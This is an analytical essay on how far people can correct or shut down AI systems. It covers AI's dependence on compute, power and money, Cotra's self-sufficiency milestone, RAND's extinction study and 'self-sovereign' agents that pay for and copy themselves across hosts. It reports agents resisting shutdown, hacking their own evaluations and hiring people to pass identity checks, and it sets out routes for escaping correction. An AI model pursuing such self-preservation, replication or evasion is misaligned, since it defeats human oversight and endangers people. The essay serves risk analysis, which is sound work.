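# Self-sustaining AI and the limits of human correction

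## What AI systems depend on, and what that dependence lets people do

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very large file of numbers, which a computer reads and multiplies each time the model produces an answer. Training sets these numbers, called the model's *weights*, and anyone with a copy of the file can run the model. Running it takes servers, electricity, a network connection and someone to pay for them. An *agent* is a model with tools that let it browse websites, run programs or spend money, as well as write text.

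People supply all of these inputs today and can withdraw them. This gives humanity a backstop called *human correction*, in which someone notices that an AI system is behaving harmfully, then stops, changes or removes it. Researchers disagree about how long this backstop will last. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, use "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Some of the experts they survey find such scenarios implausible, while others take even human extinction seriously as an outcome.

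### The inputs, and who supplies them

| What a running model needs | Who supplies it today | What withdrawing it does |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer, or anyone with a copy if the developer has published them | Ends a model that exists only on its developer's servers; cannot reach copies already in other hands |
| Compute (chips and servers) | Cloud companies and other data-centre owners | Stops the copies on those machines at once |
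| Money and accounts | A customer or sponsor, through banks and payment firms | Stops the system when its login fails or its credit runs out |
| Network | Internet providers and companies that route web traffic | Leaves the model running but out of reach |
| Power and cooling | Utilities and data-centre operators | Stops everything in the building |
| Repair | Technicians, electricians, cable crews | Little at first; then faults pile up |
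| Replacement chips | A few chip manufacturers and their suppliers | Nothing for years; then the stock of working machines shrinks |

Of the inputs AI systems depend on, people's control varies most over the weights. A developer that keeps the weights private and sells access can change the model for every user at once, or switch it off. A developer that publishes them gives up that power permanently. Bengio and colleagues point out that hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which deters casual users, but that nobody can recall copies people have already downloaded. They estimate that the best closed models are less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks. If that gap holds, a developer has at most about a year in which it can withdraw a given level of capability before a comparable open-weight model is available.

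Compute is far more concentrated. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks chips and data centres, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It puts the share owned by Chinese companies at just over 5%. Even the best-known AI developers rent most of their compute, OpenAI chiefly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic chiefly from Google and Amazon. A few companies, most of them subject to US law, could therefore shut down most of the world's large-scale AI.

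That offers limited protection against a *rogue agent*, a system acting outside the control of any person or organisation. The 71% is a share of total processing power, and a single copy of a model needs a tiny fraction of that total. A rogue agent would need only a few machines, rented from an owner who does not check customers closely. Epoch AI also cautions that its data miss some of the world's chips.

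AI systems also depend on money and accounts, because cloud companies rent machines to account holders. Usually a person or firm sponsors an agent by providing the account, the compute and the means of payment. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes ending such an agent as trivial, since the sponsor only has to shut down the process or revoke its credentials. An agent without a sponsor has to get past the provider's checks itself. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that models could not reliably pass the identity verification required for access to cloud computing.

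Cryptocurrency weakens this form of control. Whoever holds the secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet controls the money in it, and no bank can freeze it. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes how some developers now run agents inside sealed hardware that hides the key from everybody, including the person who launched the agent. It also notes that software on a blockchain, the shared ledger on which such currencies run, is hard to stop. In 2016, halting one rogue program, The DAO, took a contested change to the rules of the entire network. But an agent with its own wallet still has to pay for a server, and whoever rents out that server can switch it off even if nobody can freeze the agent's money.

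Accidental outages provide evidence of how AI services depend on the network. On 18 November 2025 a failure at Cloudflare, whose systems carry traffic for about a fifth of the world's websites, disrupted ChatGPT and Claude for about five and a half hours, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025). Cloudflare told Axios (2025) that it had no evidence of an attack. An earlier failure at Google Cloud, which VentureBeat covered, also disrupted both chatbots. In September 2026 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok reported trouble almost simultaneously, though Politis' *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Hit by Widespread Disruptions* found no confirmed common cause. These episodes show that rival AI services depend on the same few suppliers. They are poor evidence about a deliberate shutdown, because a network failure cuts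 users off from a model without necessarily stopping it, and in each case engineers were working to restore the service.

Cutting power or cooling stops the machines that AI systems run on. By OpenAI's own disclosures, its computing drew about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) calculates is enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes. Nobody can hide or quickly replace a supply on that scale. In May 2026 a cooling failure at one of Amazon's data centres in North Virginia knocked out rented servers and storage, according to CRN's *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)* (2026). The same article reports that in March, strikes during the conflict in the Middle East took Amazon's Bahrain region offline and started a fire at its site in the United Arab Emirates. Amazon advised customers in the region to back up their data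 or move their work elsewhere. Such precautions also limit how far people can stop an AI system this way, because destroying a building stops only the software that has no copy somewhere else.

Repair and replacement matter over a longer period, since most AI systems would still be running tomorrow evening if everyone who does this work stopped tomorrow. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate between Cotra, a researcher at the AI-testing organisation METR, and Lee, a technology journalist, the two discuss the people involved, including miners, workers who climb poles to replace fibre-optic cable, and night-shift staff at chip factories who know what to do when a particular machine malfunctions. Cotra calls the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC the bottleneck in making AI chips.

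Closing an account or switching off a server takes moments and harms almost nobody else, but an AI system with copies elsewhere survives it. Cutting off power or chip supplies on a wide scale would be much harder to escape, but it works slowly or shuts down hospitals and banks along with the rogue agent. Even the Cloudflare failure, which was brief and accidental, affected Shopify's online shops and the website of New Jersey's public transport system.

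### Two thresholds that people often merge

Talk of AI "surviving on its own" covers two conditions that differ enormously in difficulty.

*Online self-support* means that an AI system earns money, pays for computing and keeps itself running, while people still run the economy and infrastructure it uses. Imagine an agent that sells small programs over the internet and takes payment into a wallet that only it can open. It rents servers from two companies, and when one closes its account, it sets up a new copy with another (this copying is *replication*). Nobody owns the agent or gives it orders. But its customers are people, and people power, cool and repair the buildings that house its servers. Of the inputs in the table, it no longer depends on a sponsor's money or any particular hosting company, but it still depends on all the others. Qu and colleagues call an agent that reaches and holds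 this position "self-sovereign".

Crude relatives of this agent exist on Spore.fun, which started in 2024. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* describes how language-model agents there hold their own wallets and social-media accounts, issue digital tokens to fund their running costs, and create successor agents, some of which have died out under market pressure. This is limited evidence that agents could support themselves online, because token sales depend on buyers' appetite for novelty, and an agent that can sell tokens may not be able to earn a steady living from work.

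*Physical self-sufficiency* means that AI systems and their machines could keep running and multiplying if every human were gone, a test that Ajeya Cotra proposes in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. For example, if a plague killed everyone, self-sufficient AI systems would use robots to keep the power stations running, replace worn parts and repair the data centres' roofs. They would also mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, make chips from the wafers, and install the chips in new buildings with new power lines, so that years later there would be more AI systems than before.

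In that world, the online agent's money would be useless because nobody would be left to sell it anything, and its servers would shut down when the power grid failed. Weaker conditions fall between the two. Cotra suggests one in which a small number of unskilled people, taking instructions through earpieces, do the physical jobs that robots cannot.

### Bounded and open-ended harm

The thresholds matter because of what they might do to the total damage from an AI system that goes wrong. That total is the rate of harm summed over the time until correction:

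$$H = \int_0^{T} h(t)\,dt$$

Here *h(t)* is the harm the system does per day at time *t*, and *T* is the number of days from the start of the harm until people stop it. If the rate is constant, the formula reduces to *H = hT*.

An agent that defrauds people of $10,000 a day takes $30,000 if its host shuts it down after 3 days and $900,000 if the shutdown comes after 90 days, although it is no more dangerous on any given day in the second case. If nobody ever stops it, the total reaches $3.65 million after one year and $36.5 million after ten, and keeps rising for as long as the agent runs. The first two cases are *bounded harm*, whose total has a limit because the system causing it will be stopped in finite time. The last is *open-ended harm*, which has no such limit because nothing reliably ends it.

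Bounded harm can be very large. Suppose the same agent copies itself, so that daily losses double every ten days. Stopping it after 3 days still caps the total at about $33,000, but stopping it after 90 days caps it at roughly $74 million. Harm that nobody stops can also level off. If the victims become wary and daily losses halve every 30 days, total losses approach about $433,000 even if the agent runs for ever. So the claim that some threshold turns bounded harm into open-ended harm holds only if *T* becomes infinite, or at least nobody can promise it is finite, and the rate of harm does not die away by itself.

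*T* also has parts, because people have to notice the harm, trace it to a system, decide to act and then act. The levers in the table shorten only the last step. A cloud company can close an account in a minute, but that helps little if nobody notices the fraud for months.

Some harm carries on after the system has stopped, and the expression needs another term for it:

$$H = \int_0^{T} h(t)\,dt + R$$

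*R* is whatever harm accrues after correction. For fraud it is close to zero, because nobody new loses money, although the victims do not get theirs back. The harm from an intrusion into a company's computers mostly ends when the intruder is stopped, though stolen files stay stolen and the clean-up may take months. But if an AI system helped someone make and release a pathogen on day 2, switching the system off on day 3 would not stop the infections, which would spread from person to person until immunity, treatment or quarantine ended them. Nearly all the harm would then be part of *R*, and the system's dependence on people would not limit it.

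An AI system could rely on people for every input in the table and still contribute to a catastrophe of this kind, so the argument from dependence and the two thresholds apply mainly to harm that requires the system to keep running. Copies are an intermediate case, because shutting down the original does not stop a copy on another server, and people would have to find every copy to correct the system.

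### Where the concern came from

Worries about machines escaping human control go back to Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, but much of the vocabulary in the current discussion of self-sustaining AI comes from *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023). The researchers, who worked at METR, then called ARC Evals, wanted to know whether a language model with tools could acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to obstacles. They called these abilities "autonomous replication and adaptation". One reason they gave for measuring them was that, once a system has them, it may become much harder to put bounds on what else it can do.

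Researchers at ARC Evals built four simple agents on GPT-4 and Claude and gave them 12 tasks, of which the agents completed only the easiest. The researchers presented the work as a pilot study and warned that the results could not rule out autonomous replication and adaptation in the next generation of models. Those scores are now only of historical interest, but the term is still used, and Bengio and colleagues list the capability among those relevant to loss of control.

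### Four views of the line

One view is that people can correct AI systems until those systems become physically self-sufficient. It holds that harm stays bounded until then because, as Cotra observes, AI systems that wiped out humanity any earlier would also destroy themselves. Another view puts the threshold at online self-support, when an agent earns enough to cover its own costs and copies itself faster than people can remove it, so it no longer has an owner who can switch it off. A more pessimistic view is that people could lose the ability to correct AI while it still needs their labour because, as Holden Karnofsky argues on his blog Cold Takes, AI systems of merely human ability could come to outnumber people and command more resources. Gradualists doubt that there is a threshold, and expect dependence to fade little by little through a period in which nobody can say how replaceable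 the remaining human workers are.

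## The view that harm is bounded until AI can live without people

An AI system that killed everyone today would lose its power supply and could no longer pursue its goals. So even a system with terrible goals has a selfish reason to keep people alive as long as it cannot replace them.

This argument is attractive because it could still hold after other protections had failed. Careful training, monitoring and off-switches all rely on people getting something right, and a capable enough system might get round them. The argument's premise, that AI needs people now, is also hard to dispute. Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not be able to do without people within ten years, and Lee's median guess is fifty years, but both take the premise for granted.

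### Cotra's milestone

Cotra published her definition in Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, during a debate over whether Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 already amounted to "artificial general intelligence". She thought the model did not, partly because it could not yet run a vending machine at a profit, but she also thought the term too vague to be worth arguing over. She proposed looking instead for a "self-sufficient AI population", which, with its machines, could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human died.

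An AI population that could live without people would have to grow as well as keep its machines in repair. Cotra suggests that the AIs might at first grow in number through software alone, by finding ways to run more copies on the same hardware. Once those gains ran out, more copies would need more chips, buildings and power. Over longer periods, the AIs would have to find new materials as old sources ran short, and protect themselves against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

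An AI system that only knew how to do all this would not meet the definition. It might be able to run a power station through robots, but if human crews still did the work and few robots existed, it could struggle to build robots before the grid failed if those crews died. Cotra acknowledges that it might improvise a solution. She accepts a definition that depends on what companies have installed because she expects them to automate AI production within a couple of years of being able to.

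She argues that AI systems would have to be self-sufficient before they killed the last person, or else they would be "taking themselves down with us".

Cotra's milestone is a little stricter than this argument requires, because a system does not need to multiply forever to get what it wants. Suppose robots could keep the power on but could not make new chips, and a tenth of the remaining chips failed each year. After twenty years about 12% would still work, and in total the chips would do as much computing as the original stock would in ten years at full strength. A system that could reach its goal with that much computing would lose nothing if the people who make chips died. On self-interest alone, then, the danger could begin some way before the milestone.

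### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

Cotra's argument is about motive, while *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of the American research organisation RAND, is about means. Vermeer describes their method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. They started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and spread out, and then tried to disprove it. They considered only whether an AI system could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they counted nothing short of the death of the whole species. They looked at nuclear war, pathogens and climate change.

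Nine countries hold a little over 12,000 nuclear warheads. The team concluded that even if an AI system launched them all, some people would most likely survive, because the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland.

Pathogens were harder to dismiss. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and Vermeer writes that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To reduce eight billion people to 5,000, a disease could spare only one person in 1.6 million. It would also have to reach almost everyone, because a disease that killed everybody it infected but missed one person in a thousand would leave eight million alive. The team thought engineered pathogens might come close to killing everyone they reached, and that the main obstacle would be communities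 that isolated themselves once they saw what was happening. Vermeer's article calls this a plausible extinction threat. The passages of the study quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) are more guarded, saying that the team could not determine whether extinction was likely in this scenario and could not rule it out.

Climate change came closest to refuting the hypothesis. People could survive ordinary warming by moving, if necessary to the poles. But industry can make greenhouse gases far more potent than carbon dioxide, and some last for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer writes that a few hundred megatons of these gases would leave nowhere on Earth habitable. That is less than the weight of plastic the world makes in a year. According to The Sociable, the team called this a true extinction threat that potentially falsified their hypothesis,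 but found it unclear what part AI would play.

From these cases the team drew up four things that an AI system would need in order to wipe out humanity:

- the objective of causing extinction;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants or weapons;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection;
- the ability to survive and operate without human maintainers.

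Vermeer concludes that the attempt would fail if any of them were missing. The last is on the list because, as a pandemic spread, maintenance workers would die or stay at home, and the infrastructure that AI runs on "would almost certainly shut down". The system would still have to find and kill the people who had isolated themselves.

This covers a case that Cotra's argument leaves open. An AI system that did not care about its own survival would have no selfish reason to hold back, but on RAND's account it would still stop working before it could finish.

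### The argument in five premises

Put together, the case looks like this:

1. Until AI is physically self-sufficient, AI systems will stop running soon after people stop maintaining them.
2. Any AI system capable of killing everyone will have goals that it can pursue only while it, or a copy or successor, keeps running.
3. That system will know that it cannot yet manage without people.
4. Killing everyone takes further action after society has collapsed, so a system that stopped running at that point would leave survivors.
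5. As long as there are survivors, the harm is bounded, because they can stop the system and rebuild.

The first three premises lead to Cotra's conclusion that no such system would choose to cause human extinction. The first and fourth lead to RAND's conclusion that no such system could cause it. Without the fifth premise, neither conclusion implies that harm is bounded.

The firmest premise for now is that AI would stop running without people. Lee supports it with a thought experiment. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because so much of the knowledge exists only in the workers' heads. Cotra replies that companies will train AI systems on this knowledge because doing so is profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent system could work much of it out by trial and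 error. She also thinks superintelligent systems might skip ordinary robots and develop small self-copying machines, perhaps partly biological. If so, AI could stop depending on people with much less warning than one would expect from counting robots.

**The AI's goals require it to keep running.** In theory, almost any goal that extends into the future requires this, since a system that no longer exists cannot pursue anything. The direct evidence is thin. In *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*, Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a prominent pessimist, tells Mounk that AI systems have already tried to avoid being shut down, but in "somewhat contrived lab conditions". A model that resists shutdown in a staged test may only be finishing the task it was given.

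The premise is also false for a plausible kind of system. Paul Christiano, who was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency until 2026, argues that current training produces models that seek high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. His main example, in the lectures that Christiano and Wiblin (2026) published as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, is the Hugging Face hack, in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computers running their own evaluation. Such an agent might go on seizing control to protect its score. Or, as the blogger thezvi (2026) notes in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, it might get its reward and then not care what happens next. The prospect of the grid failing would not deter an agent of the second kind.

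Defenders of the cap on harm can answer that an agent with no interest in next week is unlikely to spend years secretly stockpiling gases. That seems right to me for score-seeking agents.

This view does not help if human extinction would achieve an AI system's goal, or if a person who wants everyone dead gives an AI system that objective. Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon refer only to "an actor" who seeks extinction, and that actor could be human.

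**The AI knows that it still needs people.** What restrains a system is its own estimate of its chances, which could be wrong. Let *p* be the chance, as the system judges it, that it could carry on without people, and *q* the chance that people will shut it down or retrain it if it does nothing. Let *W* be the value to it of a future without people and *V* the value of a future alongside them. Killing everyone then looks better to it than waiting when

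$$pW > (1-q)V$$

If a system values managing alone as much as being kept by people, and it is 95% certain that people will replace it, a 10% chance of managing alone is enough to favor breaking away, because its chance of being kept is only 5%. A system can meet this condition long before it is self-sufficient.

Defenders can object that the formula leaves out better options. A system that expected to be replaced could hide, copy itself elsewhere, or take control and keep the workforce alive. If it still needed people, almost any of these would be better for it than killing them. This objection is a good one if the system has those options and weighs them sensibly.

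A system might also cause extinction without meaning to, and then its estimate of its own chances would not matter. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a pathway to extinction in which the AI must be able to make and carry out disastrous plans but need not intend the disaster. Vermeer holds that none of RAND's scenarios could happen by accident, because each involves overcoming major obstacles. The pathway is weak evidence against his view because it models a fictional story about a superintelligent AI, which might no longer need people anyway.

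**Extinction takes further action after society collapses.** This claim holds for the pandemic scenario but fails, or nearly fails, for the greenhouse gas scenario. Once enough of the gases were in the air, warming would continue for centuries even if no AI system was still running. Almost all of the damage would fall under *R*, the term in the total harm formula for harm that comes after the system has stopped. The Sociable's account of the study supports this. It lists three minimum capabilities for the climate scenario: large-scale chemical manufacturing, concealment and the objective of extinction. Surviving without maintainers appears in the pathogen list and the general list, but not in the climate list.

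Here the defence has to rest on the years before the gases build up, when people run the chemical plants and the system would have to evade international monitoring throughout. But this defence relies on human vigilance, which the appeal to physical dependence was supposed to make unnecessary.

The study also notes that survivors of one catastrophe would be far more vulnerable to the next, so humanity could die out later even if no AI system remained to cause it. It adds that if methods were combined, each would have to achieve less on its own. Finding no extinction scenario among three candidates does not rule out a fourth.

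The premise that harm is bounded as long as there are survivors is the weakest one if "bounded" is supposed to be reassuring. RAND's team set nuclear war aside as an extinction threat but still called it cataclysmic, and a plague that left 800,000 people alive would also count as bounded harm. Christiano defines an AI takeover as a situation in which AI systems make the decisions and people cannot stop them. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover or soon after, though he does not claim that everyone would.

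An AI system's self-interest might not prevent deaths on that scale. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people, around 1% of humanity or less. The defenders' best answer is that nobody could identify those people in advance. They include a miner in Chile, a technician who knows one machine in Taiwan, and everyone who feeds and treats them, and a pandemic or nuclear war would kill them as readily as anyone else. So a system that needed people would have good reason to avoid any global catastrophe, but much less reason to avoid killing a million people in one region.

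The premise also depends on survivors being able to stop the system. Those who expect people to lose control while AI still needs human labour would deny that survivors could do so.

### What to watch, and why Cotra would not wait

Anyone who relies on this cap needs to know when it is about to end. In her debate with Lee, Cotra asks for a detailed map of how AI systems and their chips are made, showing which steps people do and which robots do, with a running count of how many people could disappear without affecting the AIs. Lee would watch the number, cost and repairability of humanoid robots. He expects specialised machines to take over 95% to 99% of many jobs and leave the rest to people, so he would learn less from tracking automation in general.

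Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, also grades progress by what would happen to a sector's output if its people or its AI systems vanished. A sector reaches "adequacy" when machines could produce anything at all without people. Farming has not reached it, since combine harvesters would sit idle. A sector reaches "parity" when losing the AIs would hurt output more than losing the people, and "supremacy" when output would rise if the people left, as in chess, where a human partner makes the computer play worse. She applies the scale to AI research and to AI production, meaning everything from power stations to chip factories. AI would become self-sufficient well before AI production reached supremacy.

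Adequacy, the point at which AI systems can just manage the work without people, would be easy to miss. Cotra observes that nobody would hand research over to AI systems that could only just do it, so nobody would learn that they could. The same is true of production, since no chipmaker would send its staff home to find out whether the factory could keep running, even poorly, without them.

Vermeer recommends cutting nuclear arsenals, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases and improving pandemic surveillance, to make extinction harder to bring about by any route. He also supports AI-safety research, but rejects halting AI development over a risk he considers highly uncertain. His measures work whether or not AI still depends on people.

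Cotra writes that it would be a mistake to put off safety measures until a self-sufficient AI population obviously exists, and in her debate with Lee she calls that milestone "pretty late". AI systems might reach it partly by manipulating or coercing people into building what they need, perhaps in secret. She also thinks they could plausibly hold firm control of the world while people still did key physical jobs.

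The warning signs of losing control of an AI that still depends on people would have little to do with robots. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports the *International AI Safety Report*'s judgement that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control, and lists what they would have to get much better at: long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. A system could acquire all of these abilities while millions of people still worked to keep its servers running. Cotra suggests asking how a misaligned system would try to become self-sufficient, and looking for those steps now. She wrote in January 2026 that if Claude Opus 4.7 tried to take over the world that summer, it would be trying to reduce its need for people, and people could watch for signs of this.

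## The view that the line is crossed online, when AI can pay for and copy itself

To be physically self-sufficient, AI would need robots, mines and chip factories. On a rival view, harm can become open-ended much earlier, while people still run all of these, because no single owner could switch off an AI system that earns its own money, rents its own servers and copies itself.

### The case without robots

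Today an agent's sponsor or hosting company can shut it down without anyone else's agreement. Those who think the line is crossed online believe an agent could escape these overseers one at a time, without replacing any human labour.

Once an agent earns enough to cover its bills, it can keep running even if its sponsor loses interest or disappears. Once it has copies at several hosting companies, it can survive the loss of any one copy, because the others keep running and can set up a replacement. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) point out that nobody can contain such an agent at a single point, in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, a study from the AI-safety group Palisade Research.

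The agent would still need people for electricity, repairs and new chips, but that would not give any particular person control over it. Shoppers depend on shops for food, yet no single shopkeeper can starve them as long as another will sell to them. Similarly, the electrician who keeps a data centre running does not know which of its customers is a rogue agent, and could not cut the power to that one alone.

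The agent would not need robots for occasional physical tasks either. Qu and colleagues mention RentaHuman, a platform through which AI agents already hire people for such work.

Qu and colleagues limit their analysis to agents that keep whatever goal their developer gave them, such as earning revenue, so this view does not require an AI system that hates people or plots against them. Such an agent might discover that spam or phishing earns more than honest work and drift into it, although nobody designed it to commit fraud. They judge that training a model to respect the law makes this less likely but does not rule it out. A sponsor who noticed the fraud could change the agent's instructions, but an agent beyond anyone's control would keep its badly chosen goal.

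Qu and colleagues think profit is one reason someone might release a self-sustaining AI. Platforms suspend accounts and change their rules, so an agent that can move elsewhere is a safer investment. Others might release one as an experiment, as the creators of Bitcoin did with their currency. Qu and colleagues cite Truth Terminal, a chatbot that runs a social-media account and a cryptocurrency wallet, as a partial example.

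But a developer who wants profit usually also wants to keep control of the money, and Qu and colleagues describe several ways to set up the copies' wallets. If all the copies share one wallet, the developer can stop them by withdrawing the funds. If each copy has its own wallet and keeps everything it earns, the developer has neither income nor control. In a third design, each copy has a private wallet but pays the developer a tax on its surplus. Qu and colleagues expect the shared and taxed designs to appear first, because developers gain from them. The taxed design looks more worrying than the shared one, because the developer has a reason to want the agents to survive but no reliable way to stop them.

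### Four levels, and what stops an agent at each

Qu and colleagues, who work at the National University of Singapore and the University of California, Berkeley, define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that can sustain its own operation by acquiring and allocating resources. It plans, decides and acts through digital interfaces, without needing people to take part in keeping it going. They break this down into four properties:

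- **Operational independence:** it can use tools, run programs and deal with online services without real-time human oversight.
- **Resource autonomy:** it can obtain and spend enough money or computing to keep going without a fixed human sponsor.
- **Persistence:** it can move, copy or restart itself on other machines, so that no single actor can easily shut it down.
- **Adaptive capability:** it can change its behaviour, strategies or tools when conditions change.

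Under this definition, an agent is persistent if one party would find it hard to shut down alone, even if a dozen companies acting together could do so within hours.

Their four levels add the properties roughly one at a time.

| Level | What the agent can do | What still stops it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks online, using accounts and computing that a sponsor provides | The sponsor, by ending the program or revoking its credentials |
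| 2. Economically self-sustained | Hold money, buy services and earn at least what it costs to run | The host, by shutting down the one place where it runs |
| 3. Replication-persistent | Start new copies and pass on its keys, instructions and memory | People who remove copies faster than new ones appear, or a change in conditions that its methods cannot handle |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Revise its own strategies, tools and code, test the changes and undo bad ones | No single company or authority; only many acting together, or a general refusal to trade with it |

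At Level 2, the agent that sells small programs may have a million dollars in its wallet, but if its only server goes down, nothing is left running to spend the money. At Level 3 it has become what Qu and colleagues call a lineage, a family of copies that can lose any one member and continue. An online threshold would fall here, because no individual has an effective off-switch any longer.

A Level 3 lineage could still be short-lived. If the marketplace where it sells programs began to require a video call with every seller, all the copies would lose their income at once. A Level 4 agent would look for another market. Qu and colleagues write that most existing agents with their own wallets depend on one source of income, typically selling novelty tokens, so one change in a platform's rules could ruin them.

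They describe the levels as a spectrum and call self-sovereign agents a near-term possibility, while acknowledging that no fully self-sovereign agent exists yet. They argue that the parts already exist: wallets, rentable servers, online work that agents can do for pay, and automatic software updates. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because the parts have to keep working together for a long time. Suppose that earning, paying, copying and updating each have a 90% chance of getting through a month without a fatal mistake, and that failures are independent. The chance that all four keep working would be about 66% for a month and less than 1% for a year. Spare copies help only if they don't all make the same mistake.

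Qu and colleagues acknowledge that long-run reliability and safe self-modification are unsolved problems, and that there is little evidence agents can earn enough to keep running. They reply that an agent could get by on narrow or intermittent work, and that running costs are falling. This reply is reasonable on cost but does little to address reliability.

### Agents that outlive their owners

An agent could also lose its owner without escaping. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* considers what happens when the owner of a wallet-holding agent dies. The agent goes on trading and paying its bills, because nothing on a blockchain shows whether the owner is dead or just inactive. The same happens if the owner loses the key that controls the agent, or if the owner is an online collective whose members gradually leave. Nobody then watches the agent, and over time its behaviour shifts towards whatever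 earns enough to keep it running. The paper calls such agents feral, after domestic animals that have gone wild.

It also points out that an agent of this kind stops when it runs out of money, but anyone who tops up its wallet can restart it, even decades later. This complicates *T*, the time until people stop the harm. A bankrupt agent harms nobody while it is stopped, but the harm has ended for good only if people delete what the agent needs to restart, or if nobody ever chooses to restart it.

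The paper is a work of fiction built around an invented technical standard for the Ethereum blockchain, dated 2035, which requires every agent to have a human owner and a named heir. The writers take turns attacking and defending the rule, with language models helping on both sides. Attackers forge proof that an owner has died to steal the owner's agents, and the defenders respond by requiring more witnesses and a waiting period. In the last round, an agent pays people to pass identity checks for it, registers a made-up human as its heir, and in effect becomes its own heir.

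None of this is evidence about what agents will do, but it does show that any rule requiring a human owner works only if someone can tell a real owner from an invented one. Bengio and colleagues reported that models could not reliably pass such checks in early 2026, but a person hired by the agent can pass them.

The paper is more practical about the controls that would remain. Since nobody can delete a program from a blockchain, people would have to limit its access to users, data and money. Websites that give access to the agent's services could delist it, and data services could refuse to supply it. Companies that issue stablecoins, cryptocurrencies tied to the value of an ordinary currency such as the dollar, could freeze its funds. This is an exception to the idea that nobody else can touch the money in a cryptocurrency wallet. The paper compares these measures to quarantine because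 they isolate the agent without killing it.

### The wallet objection

The main objection is that a wallet does much less for an agent than promoters of agent wallets claim. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) lists the idea that a wallet makes an agent autonomous among the misconceptions of the field. The paper distinguishes two kinds of autonomy. "Intelligence autonomy" is the ability to act on one's own perception and learning, which modern agents already have to a substantial degree. "Execution autonomy" is resistance to tampering, censorship and shutdown, which agents may lack because administrators can turn off the servers they run on.

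A wallet provides neither. It lets the agent pay for things without a person approving each payment. Allen and colleagues call this automation, and ordinary payment systems can do it too. Their objection is more persuasive because many of them research or work on blockchains and have little reason to play down what wallets can do. They grant that blockchain payments are harder to block than ordinary ones. They also list "unstoppable autonomous agents" among the dangers of combining AI with cryptocurrency, but consider it unsettled which dangers are realistic.

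The objection is decisive against an agent at Level 2. It also exposes a gap in the account of Level 3, where copies pass on keys, instructions and memory, but not necessarily a model's weights. If all the copies query one company's private model, that company can disable them all at once by refusing their requests, however many servers they occupy. An agent avoids this only if it can switch to another model, or if its copies run an open-weight or stolen model themselves.

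Qu and colleagues reply that an agent can spread across providers and countries, so central control "affects prevalence, not existence". The five big American owners of compute might all refuse to host it, but there are many smaller hosts, including networks in which individuals rent out their graphics chips over the internet. Allen and colleagues expect small jobs, including running a model, to be cheaper on these networks than with the large cloud companies, though they caution that nobody has compared the costs systematically.

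Each host also has little reason to refuse an agent on its own, because it would lose a customer and the agent would move to another host. Suppose 200 hosts could serve an agent, and each independently has a 99% chance of refusing it. The chance that at least one would accept it is still about 87%. This is the best argument that an online agent could keep running despite its dependence on people.

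The calculation assumes that the hosts decide separately. If a shared blacklist or a law made them refuse together, the number of hosts would matter far less. Qu and colleagues also grant that control reduces prevalence, which is a larger concession than it seems. If only two hosts in the world would serve an agent, investigators would know where to look, and the agent would be nearly as exposed as one at Level 2.

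### Whether the harm is unlimited

If an agent did get this far, the harm might still have a limit, because an agent that supports itself by selling things can grow only as far as people will buy. Say customers spend $1 million a day on what such agents offer, and each copy costs $24 a day to run, in line with a figure of about a dollar an hour that Qu and colleagues cite for one inexpensive system. The market could then support at most about 41,700 copies. If there were more, they would have to share the same income, and some would run out of money.

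This caps the rate of harm, but the total keeps rising until people remove the copies. Free-ranging cats are a useful comparison. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* cites an estimate that they kill between 1.3 and 4 billion birds a year in the United States alone. Food and territory limit how many cats there can be, but not how long the killing continues.

So the harm would be open-ended but could still be modest. People have never got rid of spam or botnets (networks of hijacked computers that criminals control), yet they live with both. Qu and colleagues cite malware and botnets as precedents to show that something rare can still matter. The same precedents suggest that a society can endure this sort of harm for decades without collapsing.

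This limit is not firm, though. An agent that steals can take whatever people own and fail to protect, which is much more than they would choose to spend. The market for agents' work could also grow. Qu and colleagues expect agents to compete hardest with freelance programmers, whose tasks are modular and easy to check. If agents came to do much of that work, boycotting them would become expensive and might never happen.

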